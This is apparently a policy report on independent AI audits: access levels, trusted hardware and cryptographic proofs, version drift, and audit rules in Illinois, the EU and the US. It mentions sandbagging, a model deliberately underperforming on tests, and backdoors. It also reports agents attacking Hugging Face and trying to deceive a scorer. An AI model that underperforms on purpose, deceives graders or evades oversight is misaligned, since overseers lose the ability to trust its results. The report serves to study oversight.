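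Access to a model's internals can be partial (grey-box) or complete (white-box). One useful kind of partial access lets an auditor see the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word. If a model gives a particular dangerous reply once in 1,000 tries, an auditor who samples 1,000 replies has a 37% chance of never seeing it, because 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.37. An auditor who can see the probabilities can calculate how likely that reply is by multiplying the probabilities of its words. Complete access adds the weights, the activations (the numbers the network computes as it processes text) and the freedom to retrain the model in any way.

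An auditor who cannot see the developer's records may have to rely on the developer's statements. Charnock and colleagues give an example from 2025, when OpenAI attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. METR could report this statement but could not check it against those results.

Auditors also need enough time. Outside evaluators had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5, although under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues say that testers with three weeks or less usually can't design new methods or rerun failed tests. An auditor with access to the weights for five days may learn less than one with a good test interface for two months.

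### The argument that black-box access is insufficient

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) made the first full argument that auditors need access to more than a model's prompts and replies. At the time, outside audits of the leading models relied mainly on this black-box access.

A language model accepts far more inputs than anyone can test, so black-box auditors have to guess which ones matter. They can easily miss a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave. A developer that knows the tests can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't help much, because its explanations often don't match how it reached the answer.

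With white-box access, auditors can use gradients, which show how small changes to an input would affect the output. Software can then search for harmful prompts methodically instead of by trial and error. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 used prompts found by running such a search on an open model. Auditors can also alter the activations directly, which sometimes triggers failures that are hard to reach with any prompt. They can also fine-tune the model by training it further on a few examples. A small number of harmful examples can undo most of a model's safety training, so fine-tuning can reveal abilities that refusals conceal.

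Casper and colleagues use the example of flattery to show what an auditor might learn by inspecting a model's activations. Suppose the auditor wants to know whether the model adjusts its answers to suit conservative or liberal users. Comparing its replies to the two groups may turn up examples, but finding none proves little. If a classifier can't predict from the activations which kind of user the model is talking to, that is stronger evidence that the model won't adjust its answers, though a better classifier might still succeed.

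They also ask for "outside-the-box" access, which covers code, training data, documentation and internal test results. For example, researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful and child-abuse-related material that others had overlooked. An auditor who knows what the developer has already tested can also spend the time on something else.

Google had taken the opposite position in 2021, telling the EU that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance, such as testing its inputs and outputs, than access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a more careful case for black-box testing as the minimum any auditor should have. Such tests work on any kind of model and show how the system behaves. Treating them as a minimum is compatible with wanting more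 access, because an auditor who finds a dangerous concept in the activations still has to test whether the model acts on it.

In later sandbagging experiments by the AI Security Institute, retraining the models worked better than examining their internals. For a claim about a capability threshold, permission to retrain a model may therefore be more useful than permission to examine its internals.

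Internal evidence can also make a report worse. Yoo (2026), in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, had a small AI model write 600 audit reports on 60 passages from AI laws and policies. The passage and instructions stayed the same while the supporting evidence varied. Some reports had only quotations and notes drawn from the passage. Others had readings of a second model's internal workings as it processed the passage. Human reviewers scored 240 of the reports from 1 to 5:

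| Evidence supplied | Citations per report | Support from the passage | Misuse of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotations and notes | 3.87 | 4.52 | 1.00 |
| Internal readings | 10.13 | 3.25 | 2.50 |

Yoo then supplied internal readings from a different passage. The AI auditor still cited an average of 9.65 items per report. In 39 of the 60 reports, it was largely right about the policy but seriously misused the evidence, and only 3 of those 39 included a warning that the evidence was weak. Reports based on both quotations and the correct readings were slightly more useful than those based on quotations alone, but they misused evidence more.

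The experiment suggests that any auditor could check internal evidence by replacing it with irrelevant material and seeing whether the conclusion changes. If it doesn't, the report should not cite the internal evidence as a reason for the conclusion. The experiment doesn't show that internal evidence is unhelpful to a human expert looking for a hidden ability, because the models were small and the answers were in the passages.

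### Why developers limit access

Protecting trade secrets is one reason to limit what auditors can see. Charnock and colleagues explain that word probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its design. Evaluators who work for several companies may also carry know-how from one to another without meaning to.

Security is a more serious concern, because an auditor who tests the filters learns how to defeat them, and the auditor's notes would help attackers if they leaked. A malicious evaluator could use the helpful-only version to plan a cyberattack. Test transcripts may contain dangerous information about pathogens. Brundage and colleagues add that privacy law restricts the sharing of some datasets and that export controls may limit which foreign nationals can see certain material. Supervising auditors also takes staff time and can delay a release.

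Casper and colleagues reply that employees may be more likely than auditors to pass on know-how, because AI companies regularly hire one another's researchers. This is a good answer to concerns about trade secrets, but it is less convincing about the model's weights, because every additional copy gives thieves another target. The best arrangements therefore let auditors use the weights without taking a copy.

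### Access without disclosure

The simplest arrangement is for auditors to work at the developer's offices on its computers. More than 300 experts from about 80 countries already inspect nuclear sites for the International Atomic Energy Agency. Companies planning a merger similarly use "clean teams", whose members see confidential files but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. On-site review can give an auditor full access, but it requires travel and close supervision. Outsiders still have to trust the auditor's account, and the developer may be able to watch the tests and learn what they contain.

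Auditors can also work remotely through an interface that runs their analyses on the weights without letting them copy the weights. Such an interface is hard to design because the results of some calculations would let an auditor reconstruct part of the model.

After an audit, the auditor can protect secrets by publishing the report with sensitive passages redacted. This takes little effort but proves nothing to the public. It helps if the auditor has read the removed passages and states whether they weaken the published conclusion.

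#### Trusted hardware

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer whose chip encrypts everything in memory, so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The chip also signs a record of the software it has loaded, a process called attestation. The record contains hashes, short codes calculated from files. Changing a file changes its hash, so an outsider can confirm which software is running before sending it anything secret.

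*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) used this technology to link a test result to a particular model. The developer sends its encrypted model to the enclave, and the auditor sends the encrypted test. The enclave runs the test and publishes the score with hashes of the model, test code and questions. A customer can later ask for proof that a reply came from the model with that score, provided the developer also runs its product in an enclave.

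The researchers tried this with a version of Llama 3.1 8B that they had compressed to fit in memory. Processing 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) cost $0.12 on a graphics chip (GPU) and about 22 times as much, $2.61, on ordinary processors. Using the enclave, on similar processors, roughly doubled that to $5.80. The compressed model scored 51.4% on MMLU and the full-precision original scored 58.9%, so a valid certificate for the compressed version could still mislead someone using the original.

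Enclaves that include GPUs have since greatly reduced the method's overhead. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts it at under 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and close to zero for one with 70 billion. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reported in April that these enclaves could not yet span several GPUs, which the largest models require. By August, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) had described a newer system that also encrypts the links between GPUs.

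In November, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) reported in *Double Blind Evals* the first such test to combine one organisation's proprietary model with another's secret questions. They ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private prompts from the AILuminate safety benchmark, and separately on prompts from Singapore's AI safety institute about content harmful in that country. Google did not see the prompts, and the evaluators did not see the model's weights. Each side can also hide parts of its code if software confirms that those parts call only approved functions that can't send data out. The computing overhead was under 5%.

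This protects the questions from contamination and the model from theft. The parties still have to trust the chip makers and assume that the shared software has no serious flaw. Trask and colleagues argue that a cloud provider could break the secrecy only by colluding with a chip maker. In their pilot, Google owned both the model and the cloud, so the evaluators relied on the chip maker not to collude with Google. Their design gives the evaluator only total scores. An auditor would need to negotiate for transcripts, because the scoring errors described earlier show up only in the raw output.

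#### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For a language model, the developer publishes the model's design and a commitment, such as a hash, that ties it to one set of secret weights, then attaches a proof to each reply. The auditor checks the proof to confirm that the committed weights produced that reply, without having to trust a chip maker.

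Computing the proof takes most of the time. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) prove how well a committed model predicts test text chosen for the audit. Proving the operations they measured, on texts of 512 tokens, took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking a proof took less than half a second. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a method that extends to DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, and keeps the checking time constant. An agent test may generate millions of tokens, so an auditor would probably ask for proofs of only a sample.

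Such proofs do not hide the questions from the provider. In *NanoZK* (2026), the weights stay secret from the auditor, but the provider reads every prompt. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) points out that a proof shows only that some secret weights of the declared shape give the stated output, so a provider could commit to weights that do almost no real computation and still produce valid proofs. The auditor therefore needs separate evidence that the committed weights are the ones the product uses.

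These methods can establish that a particular model got a particular score, but not that the test was a good one. If an auditor had used the faulty version of TruthfulQA that always listed the correct options first, an enclave would have certified the model's score of 100%, and a cryptographic proof of it would have been just as valid. The model may also recognise the test or deliberately underperform. Someone still has to examine the questions, the scoring and the elicitation.

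### How findings expire

A hash identifies one set of weights, but most businesses rent a model by name and can't see what runs under that name. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) measured how long an audit of such a model stays accurate. In the experiment, a model acting for an investment fund reads a start-up's pitch and a founder's profile, then decides whether to invest and how much. The pitch stays the same while the founder's name and university change, so any difference in treatment comes from those details.

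Facchini gave each model 216 founder profiles, 25 times each, for 5,400 calls per run. He tested four models in September 2025 and six in September 2026, then ran six models on each of six different pitches in October 2026. The total was 248,400 calls to models from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek, Mistral and Anthropic.

By the second date, Google and Mistral had retired their models from the first round, and the company hosting DeepSeek's model had withdrawn it from the service Facchini used. Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under the same dated name, and it behaved differently. Its preference for founders from elite universities, measured as the gap between average investments, fell from 0.47 standard deviations in 2025 to 0.37 a year later. Its preference for French names over white American names fell from 0.30 to zero.

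Taken together, the nine effects Facchini measured differed between the two dates by more than chance would explain (*p* = 0.005). No single change was significant under the strictest test, which treats the 36 founder names as the sample. Five weeks later the university effect was 0.38, so the model was fairly stable over that shorter period. OpenAI may have changed how it served the model or replaced the model itself, but Facchini's 2025 records don't show which model answered.

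The replacement models also differed from the originals. Among founders who received funding, DeepSeek's old model gave those from elite universities €30,435 more than the others, while its successor gave them only €9,403 more. But the gap between elite-university founders and others in how often they received any money grew from 7 to 33 percentage points. The bias had moved from the amount to the decision to fund, so an auditor who looked only at the amounts would have thought it was shrinking.

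The preference for elite universities persisted, though its size and form varied. It appeared in all 16 runs on the original pitch and was statistically significant in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and pitch. Facchini explains this with a theory of "evidence anchoring", in which a whole class of models shares the bias, probably because developers train them on similar data, but the audit evidence applies only to one version on one date. When the provider changes the version, the evidence no longer applies, even if the bias remains.

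One solution is to test for the bias across a provider's successive models. Another is to tie the evidence to a fixed version, which requires the provider to keep versions stable, announce changes in advance and identify in every reply the version that produced it. A business that runs an open model on its own computers already controls when the model changes.

A fixed model name is not enough. GPT-4.1 had one, and so did Claude Fable 5.1, whose university effect went from 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks. With only one repeat, Facchini can't tell whether that was a lasting change or ordinary variation. Providers' promises don't solve the problem either. In documents from six companies, Facchini found no contract that guaranteed a stable model, and notice periods ranged from none to six months. OpenAI and Mistral both had a policy of six months' notice but gave only three for models in the study.

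The study covers only one task, and Facchini developed the theory after seeing the first two rounds of data. Three of the four successors were tested a year after the originals, so the comparison mixes the effect of a new model with that of time. Some investors would also defend a preference for elite degrees. These limits don't justify omitting the version and date from an audit, because readers then can't tell which model it describes.

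### Audit trails

To judge whether a finding still applies, an auditor needs to know what has changed since the test. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a dated record of technical events and the decisions behind them, in a form that reveals later tampering. The record would cover the training data, model versions, test results and settings, along with who approved each release, who waived a requirement, and why.

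They give the example of a bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, investigators need to know which version the customer used, what instructions and settings were active, and whether anyone had made an emergency change. In many companies that information is scattered across code logs, configuration files and emails. With an audit trail, the investigators could look up the date and see which tests supported the release and who approved it.

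A common way to make tampering visible is to store in each entry a hash of the previous entry, so that altering an old entry breaks the chain. The hashes can't show that an entry was true when written, or that staff recorded every change. Auditors should therefore compare a sample of entries with other evidence, such as bills from the model's provider. Facchini did this for three of the 2025 models, and the number of tokens billed matched the study's records to within a few per cent.

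### When to test again

A fixed schedule is a poor fit for a system that can change on any day. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the conditions on which it depends, such as the model version, the safeguards and the way customers reach the system. If one of those conditions changes, the finding would lapse or drop to a lower level of assurance until someone reviews it. Drawing on their proposals and Facchini's, an auditor could ask for a new test after any of these events:

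- The provider replaces, redirects or announces the retirement of a model.
- The developer trains the model further or changes its filters, instructions or tools.
- The company offers the system to a new group of users or gives it new permissions.
- A serious incident reveals a failure that the tests missed.

Things that change slowly, such as safety culture and incident handling, need a thorough review perhaps once or twice a year. Things that change quickly need continuous monitoring, in which software repeats a small set of tests and raises an alarm when the results shift. This is the only practical way to catch changes the provider doesn't announce.

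Monitoring software needs a sensible threshold for raising an alarm. If a weekly test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93%. The auditor should first measure how much results vary when nothing has changed, then confirm any alarm with a larger sample. Brundage and colleagues note that people have not agreed on how large a change in capability should require a new certificate. The auditor and the company should settle this before monitoring starts, because a company that has just seen a bad result has a reason to call the change minor.

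### One update, finding by finding

On October 8, 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It announced this in a changelog, but customers could keep using the old name. Suppose that an investment fund was using the model and had passed an audit in September. The university results below are Facchini's, and the other findings are invented:

| Finding in September | Status after the update |
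|---|---|
| The model favours elite universities, with an effect size of 0.41 | Expired. The new model's effect was 0.61 |
| The model funds every founder, so university doesn't affect the decision | Expired until retested. The new model also funded every founder |
| Instructions hidden in a pitch did not change the model's decision in 300 attempts | Expired until the auditor repeats the attacks |
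| A partner at the fund reviews every recommendation before paying | Stands, if the fund has kept the procedure |
| The fund keeps every prompt and reply in a log that staff can't alter | Stands, if the logging system is unchanged |

The expired findings are still true of the old model, so they remain the right evidence if a founder complains about a decision made on September 20. For a decision made on October 20, the auditor needs results from the new model, even if they turn out to match the old ones.

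The findings that still hold may also need to be rechecked. If the partners approved larger investments in elite founders because they had learned to expect a certain gap, a bigger gap could make their review less effective even if the procedure stayed the same.

The update also lets the auditor test whether the fund's staff notice when a provider changes the model, as the fund might have claimed in September. The auditor can compare the date of the redirect with the date of its first mention in the fund's records. If the fund was still citing the 0.41 figure in November, the auditor should report that its monitoring failed.

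## What do laws and pledges now require?

Most rules in force require developers to test their models and disclose something about the results, but far fewer require them to let an outsider judge the work. Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers, starting in 2028. The US federal government relies on voluntary arrangements. The European Union requires testing by law but covers outside evaluators mainly in a voluntary code.

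| Instrument | Who is covered | What outsiders check | Who sees the results | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers with a model trained on more than 10²⁶ operations and annual revenue above $500 million | Compliance with the rules on risk frameworks and disclosure, every year | The public and two state offices, with redactions | Disclosure in 2027, audits in 2028 |
| California SB 53 | Same thresholds | No audit required | The public, in the developer's own summary | January 2026 |
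| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same revenue threshold | No audit required | The public, in the developer's own summary | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Under the code, outside evaluators test the model, with exceptions | The EU's AI Office, and sometimes the public in summary | Duties in August 2025, enforcement in August 2026 |
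| US executive order, June 2026 | Models that the government designates, if their developers volunteer | Government testing before release | The government and the developer | 2026 |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Six companies that signed | Whether safety controls work as intended | A committee of the company's board | Auditor hired by December 31, 2026 |

### Illinois: who must have an audit

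The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026 with support from both parties. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records votes of 110 to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate.

The audit requirement applies to a "large frontier developer". This is a company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning, and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. A start-up with a very large model but little revenue doesn't need an audit. Neither does a hospital or bank that builds a product on someone else's model, so the Act has no equivalent of the application audit that Mökander and colleagues proposed.

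The Act also covers only catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user. A chatbot that gave thousands of patients the wrong dose would fall outside this definition.

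The figure of 50 people could cause problems for companies that already have a framework. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, defines severe harm to people as thousands of deaths or grave injuries. A company could follow such a framework perfectly and still have no plan for an attack that injured 200 people. An Illinois auditor would have to check whether the framework covers risks of the size the Act specifies and whether the company followed it.

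### How test results enter the Illinois audit

The audit covers compliance with Section 10 of the Act. The deadlines for reporting incidents and the protections for whistleblowers are in other sections, so the auditor does not have to check them. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, describes the audit as covering the Act's obligations in general, but the enacted text is narrower.

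Under Section 10, a large developer must write and publish a frontier AI framework and then comply with it. The framework has to describe the developer's approach to ten matters. Several of these depend on evaluations:

- the capability thresholds it uses to identify models that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it assesses models against them
- the safeguards it applies in response to the results
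- how it reviews the results before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
- how it uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards
- how it manages risks from internal use, including a model that gets round its overseers.

The Act uses the developer's own promises as criteria for the audit, so an auditor needs test results to decide whether the developer kept them. The Act does not name any tests, set the thresholds or define an acceptable score.

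For example, the invented developer from earlier promised to add safeguards unless its model's true success rate was below 20%, and a score of 18% on 50 tasks was too uncertain to show that it was. If the developer released the model without the safeguards, the auditor should report that it broke its framework. Suppose a competitor's model had the same result, but the competitor's framework requires safeguards only when the model *scores* 20% or more. The competitor could release its model without safeguards and still comply. A third company with the same result and a threshold of 40% would also comply, by a wide margin.

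This gives developers a reason to write loose or vague frameworks, since a precise promise is easier to break. The Act partly guards against this. Frameworks are public, so critics can compare them, and developers must describe how they incorporate national and international standards. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. An auditor can therefore establish when a threshold changed and whether the company had just received a bad result, but the Act does not forbid the change.

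Leaving numbers out of the law is defensible. Even OpenAI found some of its thresholds for biological capability difficult to set, and a figure written into law in 2026 might refer to a test that is useless by 2028. But without numbers, readers can't learn from an Illinois audit whether a company that complied is safer than one that didn't.

The auditor also gets test results from the developer's public reports. When a large developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish machine-readable summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. The auditor can compare these summaries with the full results and might find that the developer left out an unfavourable run.

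Section 10 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable. If a developer reported a wrong score because it had misconfigured a test, the auditor would have to examine what the staff knew and how carefully they had checked. An honest mistake might not break the law, but readers would still need the correction.

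### What the Illinois auditor is entitled to see

The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the Act. The developer may impose security rules, such as requiring the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises and restricting note-taking and copying.

This gives an auditor strong access to records, but the Act refers to "materials" and does not mention access to a model. The auditor has no explicit right to query a version without safeguards, inspect the weights or run new tests. It could argue that it needs to repeat a test to check a published result, and the developer could reply that transcripts are enough. If the developer wins, the audit will be close to the indirect verification that Lam and colleagues described, with the same risk of missing a dangerous ability.

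The Illinois General Assembly required auditors to have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor must also follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, but the Act does not identify them.

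### The Illinois report and its readers

The report must contain:

- whether the developer has substantially complied with Section 10
- any material deviations, with an explanation of each and recommendations for improvement
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether it has appointed senior staff to run them and given them enough power
- the audit's methods and the kinds of information the auditor reviewed
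- the people who took part, their conflicts of interest and how the auditor managed them
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

Readers would learn from the fourth item how much the evaluators saw, which they often can't tell from today's outside evaluations. However, the Act doesn't define "substantially complied" or "material deviations". If a safety test were completed two days after release, one auditor might treat the delay as a technicality, while another might treat it as a serious failure because the result came too late to be used in the release decision.

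The developer has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer may redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it redacted and why, as far as it safely can. It must keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is in use, plus five years.

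The Act is less clear about whether state officials will see the full report. It allows them to ask for access to the report "with redactions", which suggests that they won't. But it also exempts any unredacted audit report in their possession from public records requests, so they might sometimes receive one. If they see only the redacted version, a developer could remove the test scores behind a finding, and the attorney general would have to decide whether to sue without having seen those scores.

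### When the Illinois duties start, and what happens if a developer ignores them

Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, says that most of the Act's provisions, including the requirement to report on new models, take effect on January 1, 2027, and that the duty to have a framework starts on January 1, 2028. The audit duty starts on that later date or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever comes last.

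The Act requires a developer to retain an auditor every year but sets no deadline for completing the audit. The 30-day publication period begins only when the developer receives the report, so the first public reports may not appear until well into 2028 and could describe models that the developer has already replaced.

Under the Illinois law, a developer that fails to have an audit, breaks its own framework or makes a prohibited statement risks a civil penalty. The maximum is $1 million the first time and $3 million each time after that. Only the attorney general can bring a case. A critical audit does not trigger a penalty automatically, but it could give the attorney general evidence that the developer had broken its framework. The Illinois law is stronger in this respect than New York City's law on hiring software, under which an employer complies by publishing its audit, whatever the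 results.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. The first penalty of a million dollars is at most 0.2% of the revenue of any company the audit duty covers. It is also about the lowest price that Brundage and colleagues estimated for an AAL-2 audit, so a developer could save little or nothing by having a thorough audit instead of paying the penalty. Bad publicity and the higher penalty for later violations are probably better reasons to comply.

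A developer may eventually be able to comply with Illinois law by following federal rules instead. The state agency can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as equivalent. It must require independent audits of the developer's risk assessments and incident reporting that are at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois, so a voluntary pledge would not qualify.

### California and New York: disclosure without an audit

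Illinois copied much of its frontier AI law from California's and New York's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing a regulatory template, and the audit as Illinois's most notable addition. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* also finds "no analog in California or New York law" for the audit.

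California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. Large developers must publish a framework, follow it, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a model. They must also state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, but a company that used none can comply by saying so. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

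In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53, which became law in 2025, does not require an audit.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The legislature amended it in 2026 to bring it closer to California's law, but the two still differ on how quickly developers must report a serious incident. According to Levi and colleagues, developers have 72 hours in New York and Illinois but 15 days in California.

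In all three states, the public gets the developer's account of its own tests. In California and New York, officials who doubt that account must investigate it themselves or wait for a whistleblower or an incident. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls the Illinois approach a shift from transparency to verification.

Incident reports are a limited substitute for audits. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody was killed or injured. Under the Illinois definitions, which were not yet in force, the attack would probably have counted as a "critical safety incident" only if the agents had used deception to subvert OpenAI's controls in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The agents did try to deceive the automatic scorer, but lawyers could dispute whether a scorer is a control and how much the risk had risen. An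 auditor could examine the faulty test environment without settling that dispute, if the framework had promised a secure environment.

### State bills on auditors and verification bodies

Some state bills concern the organisations that would assess AI developers. California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have the state set standards for private verification bodies, which would then assess developers that volunteer. The original version would have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits over harm caused by their models. Such protection could attract more companies than a penalty would, but it would also make a certificate from a lenient body more valuable. Virginia's HB 797 also concerns independent verification organisations.

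California's AB 1405, also from 2025, would create a registry of AI auditors, run by a state agency that would publish their details and accept reports of misconduct. A hospital choosing an auditor could check the registry, but enrolment alone would not prove that the auditor could run a sound test. Neither California bill, as introduced, would set a performance level for models or require developers to have them audited.

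### The European Union: mandatory tests, voluntary rules on outsiders

The EU's AI Act has stricter rules on testing than any of the three states. These rules apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which a model is presumed to have if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Act sets no minimum revenue for developers.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk to evaluate it with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, and to carry out and document adversarial testing. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. It must include the evaluation results in its technical documentation and give that documentation on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these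 models. The Act does not require the provider to publish the results or hire an auditor.

The details are in the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Companies that sign this voluntary code can use it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, while those that don't have to show it another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

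A signatory must test its model for systemic risks and also have qualified independent evaluators test it. The two main exceptions are when the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, and when the signatory looked early for suitable evaluators and could not find any. The second exception could plausibly apply because there are few qualified evaluators, but the AI Office has to check that the signatory really searched.

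The company then sends the office a report on the model that includes its evaluation results, any available reports from the outside evaluators, and random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The samples could reveal scoring errors that make correct answers look wrong. The public may get only a summary, and only if publication is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks.

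Under the code, the company itself assesses whether it followed its framework, at least once a year, and sends its assessment to the AI Office. The outside evaluators don't have to judge this. An Illinois auditor does judge compliance, but has no explicit right to test the model. A developer that operates in both Illinois and Europe could give its Illinois auditor the European evaluators' reports, so that the auditor has independent test results to compare with the company's.

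Article 92 also allows the Commission to test a model itself, either when a company's information is insufficient or to investigate systemic risks. It can appoint independent experts to do the testing. It can request access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including source code. This power is more useful than the Illinois right to "materials" if the dispute is about what a model can do.

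The duties on general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later. Providers of models that were already on the market when the duties began have until August 2, 2027, to comply. The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These dates are separate from those for "high-risk" systems, such as hiring software. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules, in some cases until August 2028, but proposed no change to the dates for evaluating general-purpose models. High-risk systems also have their own compliance check before sale, which the provider carries out itself for most systems, including hiring software.

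### The US executive order: voluntary testing in confidence

On June 2, 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order on the security of advanced AI. It asks companies to let the government test their most powerful models up to 30 days before release, Michigan Public reported in *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026) explains that the order calls for a classified benchmarking process to determine when a model should become a "covered frontier model". The National Security Agency decides which models qualify, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. The decision depends on cyber capability, so a model that was dangerous mainly because it could help with biological weapons might not be designated.

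Testing before release has an advantage over an annual audit because the developer can repair a flaw before anyone exploits it. It also lets officials use secret knowledge of real attacks. But the developer can decline to be tested, and outsiders can't judge the tests. In August, Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the government had no plans to publish its framework for vetting models and would share the details only with selected companies.

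The reasons for keeping test questions secret apply less strongly to the criteria, such as which results would lead officials to advise against release. Without published criteria or a reported conclusion, this is a confidential outside evaluation that gives the public little assurance. If the results were classified, a state auditor might not be able to use the evaluation either.

### The White House accord and the December deadlines

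On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a two-page accord called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains, each company agreed to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor the model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and unintended hacking by the model.
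2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outsider assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the other three layers and ensures that the company fixes the problems they find.

The accord text in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* describes the outsider as an "external auditor or evaluator". The task is closer to auditing, because it involves judging the controls against what the company intended. Test results could be important evidence. If a company intended a monitor to stop agents from attacking outside systems, the auditor could stage attacks and count how many the monitor stopped. But the accord doesn't specify how many it should stop, and none of the four layers includes publishing the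 results.

Under the third layer, the outsider could examine a model that the company never releases, because the first layer includes monitoring during training. An Illinois auditor can do so only as far as the Act and the company's framework deal with internal use.

The accord created no legal duties. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) noted that the government had announced no means of enforcing it. Trump called the accord morally binding and praised the companies for policing themselves. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that the companies were already doing some of what the accord asks, or had promised to. It quoted the computer scientist Robin Jia, who was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing", and Alex Pascal of the Berkman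 Klein Center for Internet and Society, who argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. The accord says that turning the steps into law may make sense over time.

At first the four commitments had no dates. On December 3 the companies agreed to a set of deadlines with the government's AI task force, which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

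| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance |

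The auditor must be in place a month before the company needs to have the standards that the auditor would use as criteria. Hiring the auditor early could help if the auditor points out that a draft standard is too vague to check. But an auditor who helps write the standard may later be reluctant to criticise it.

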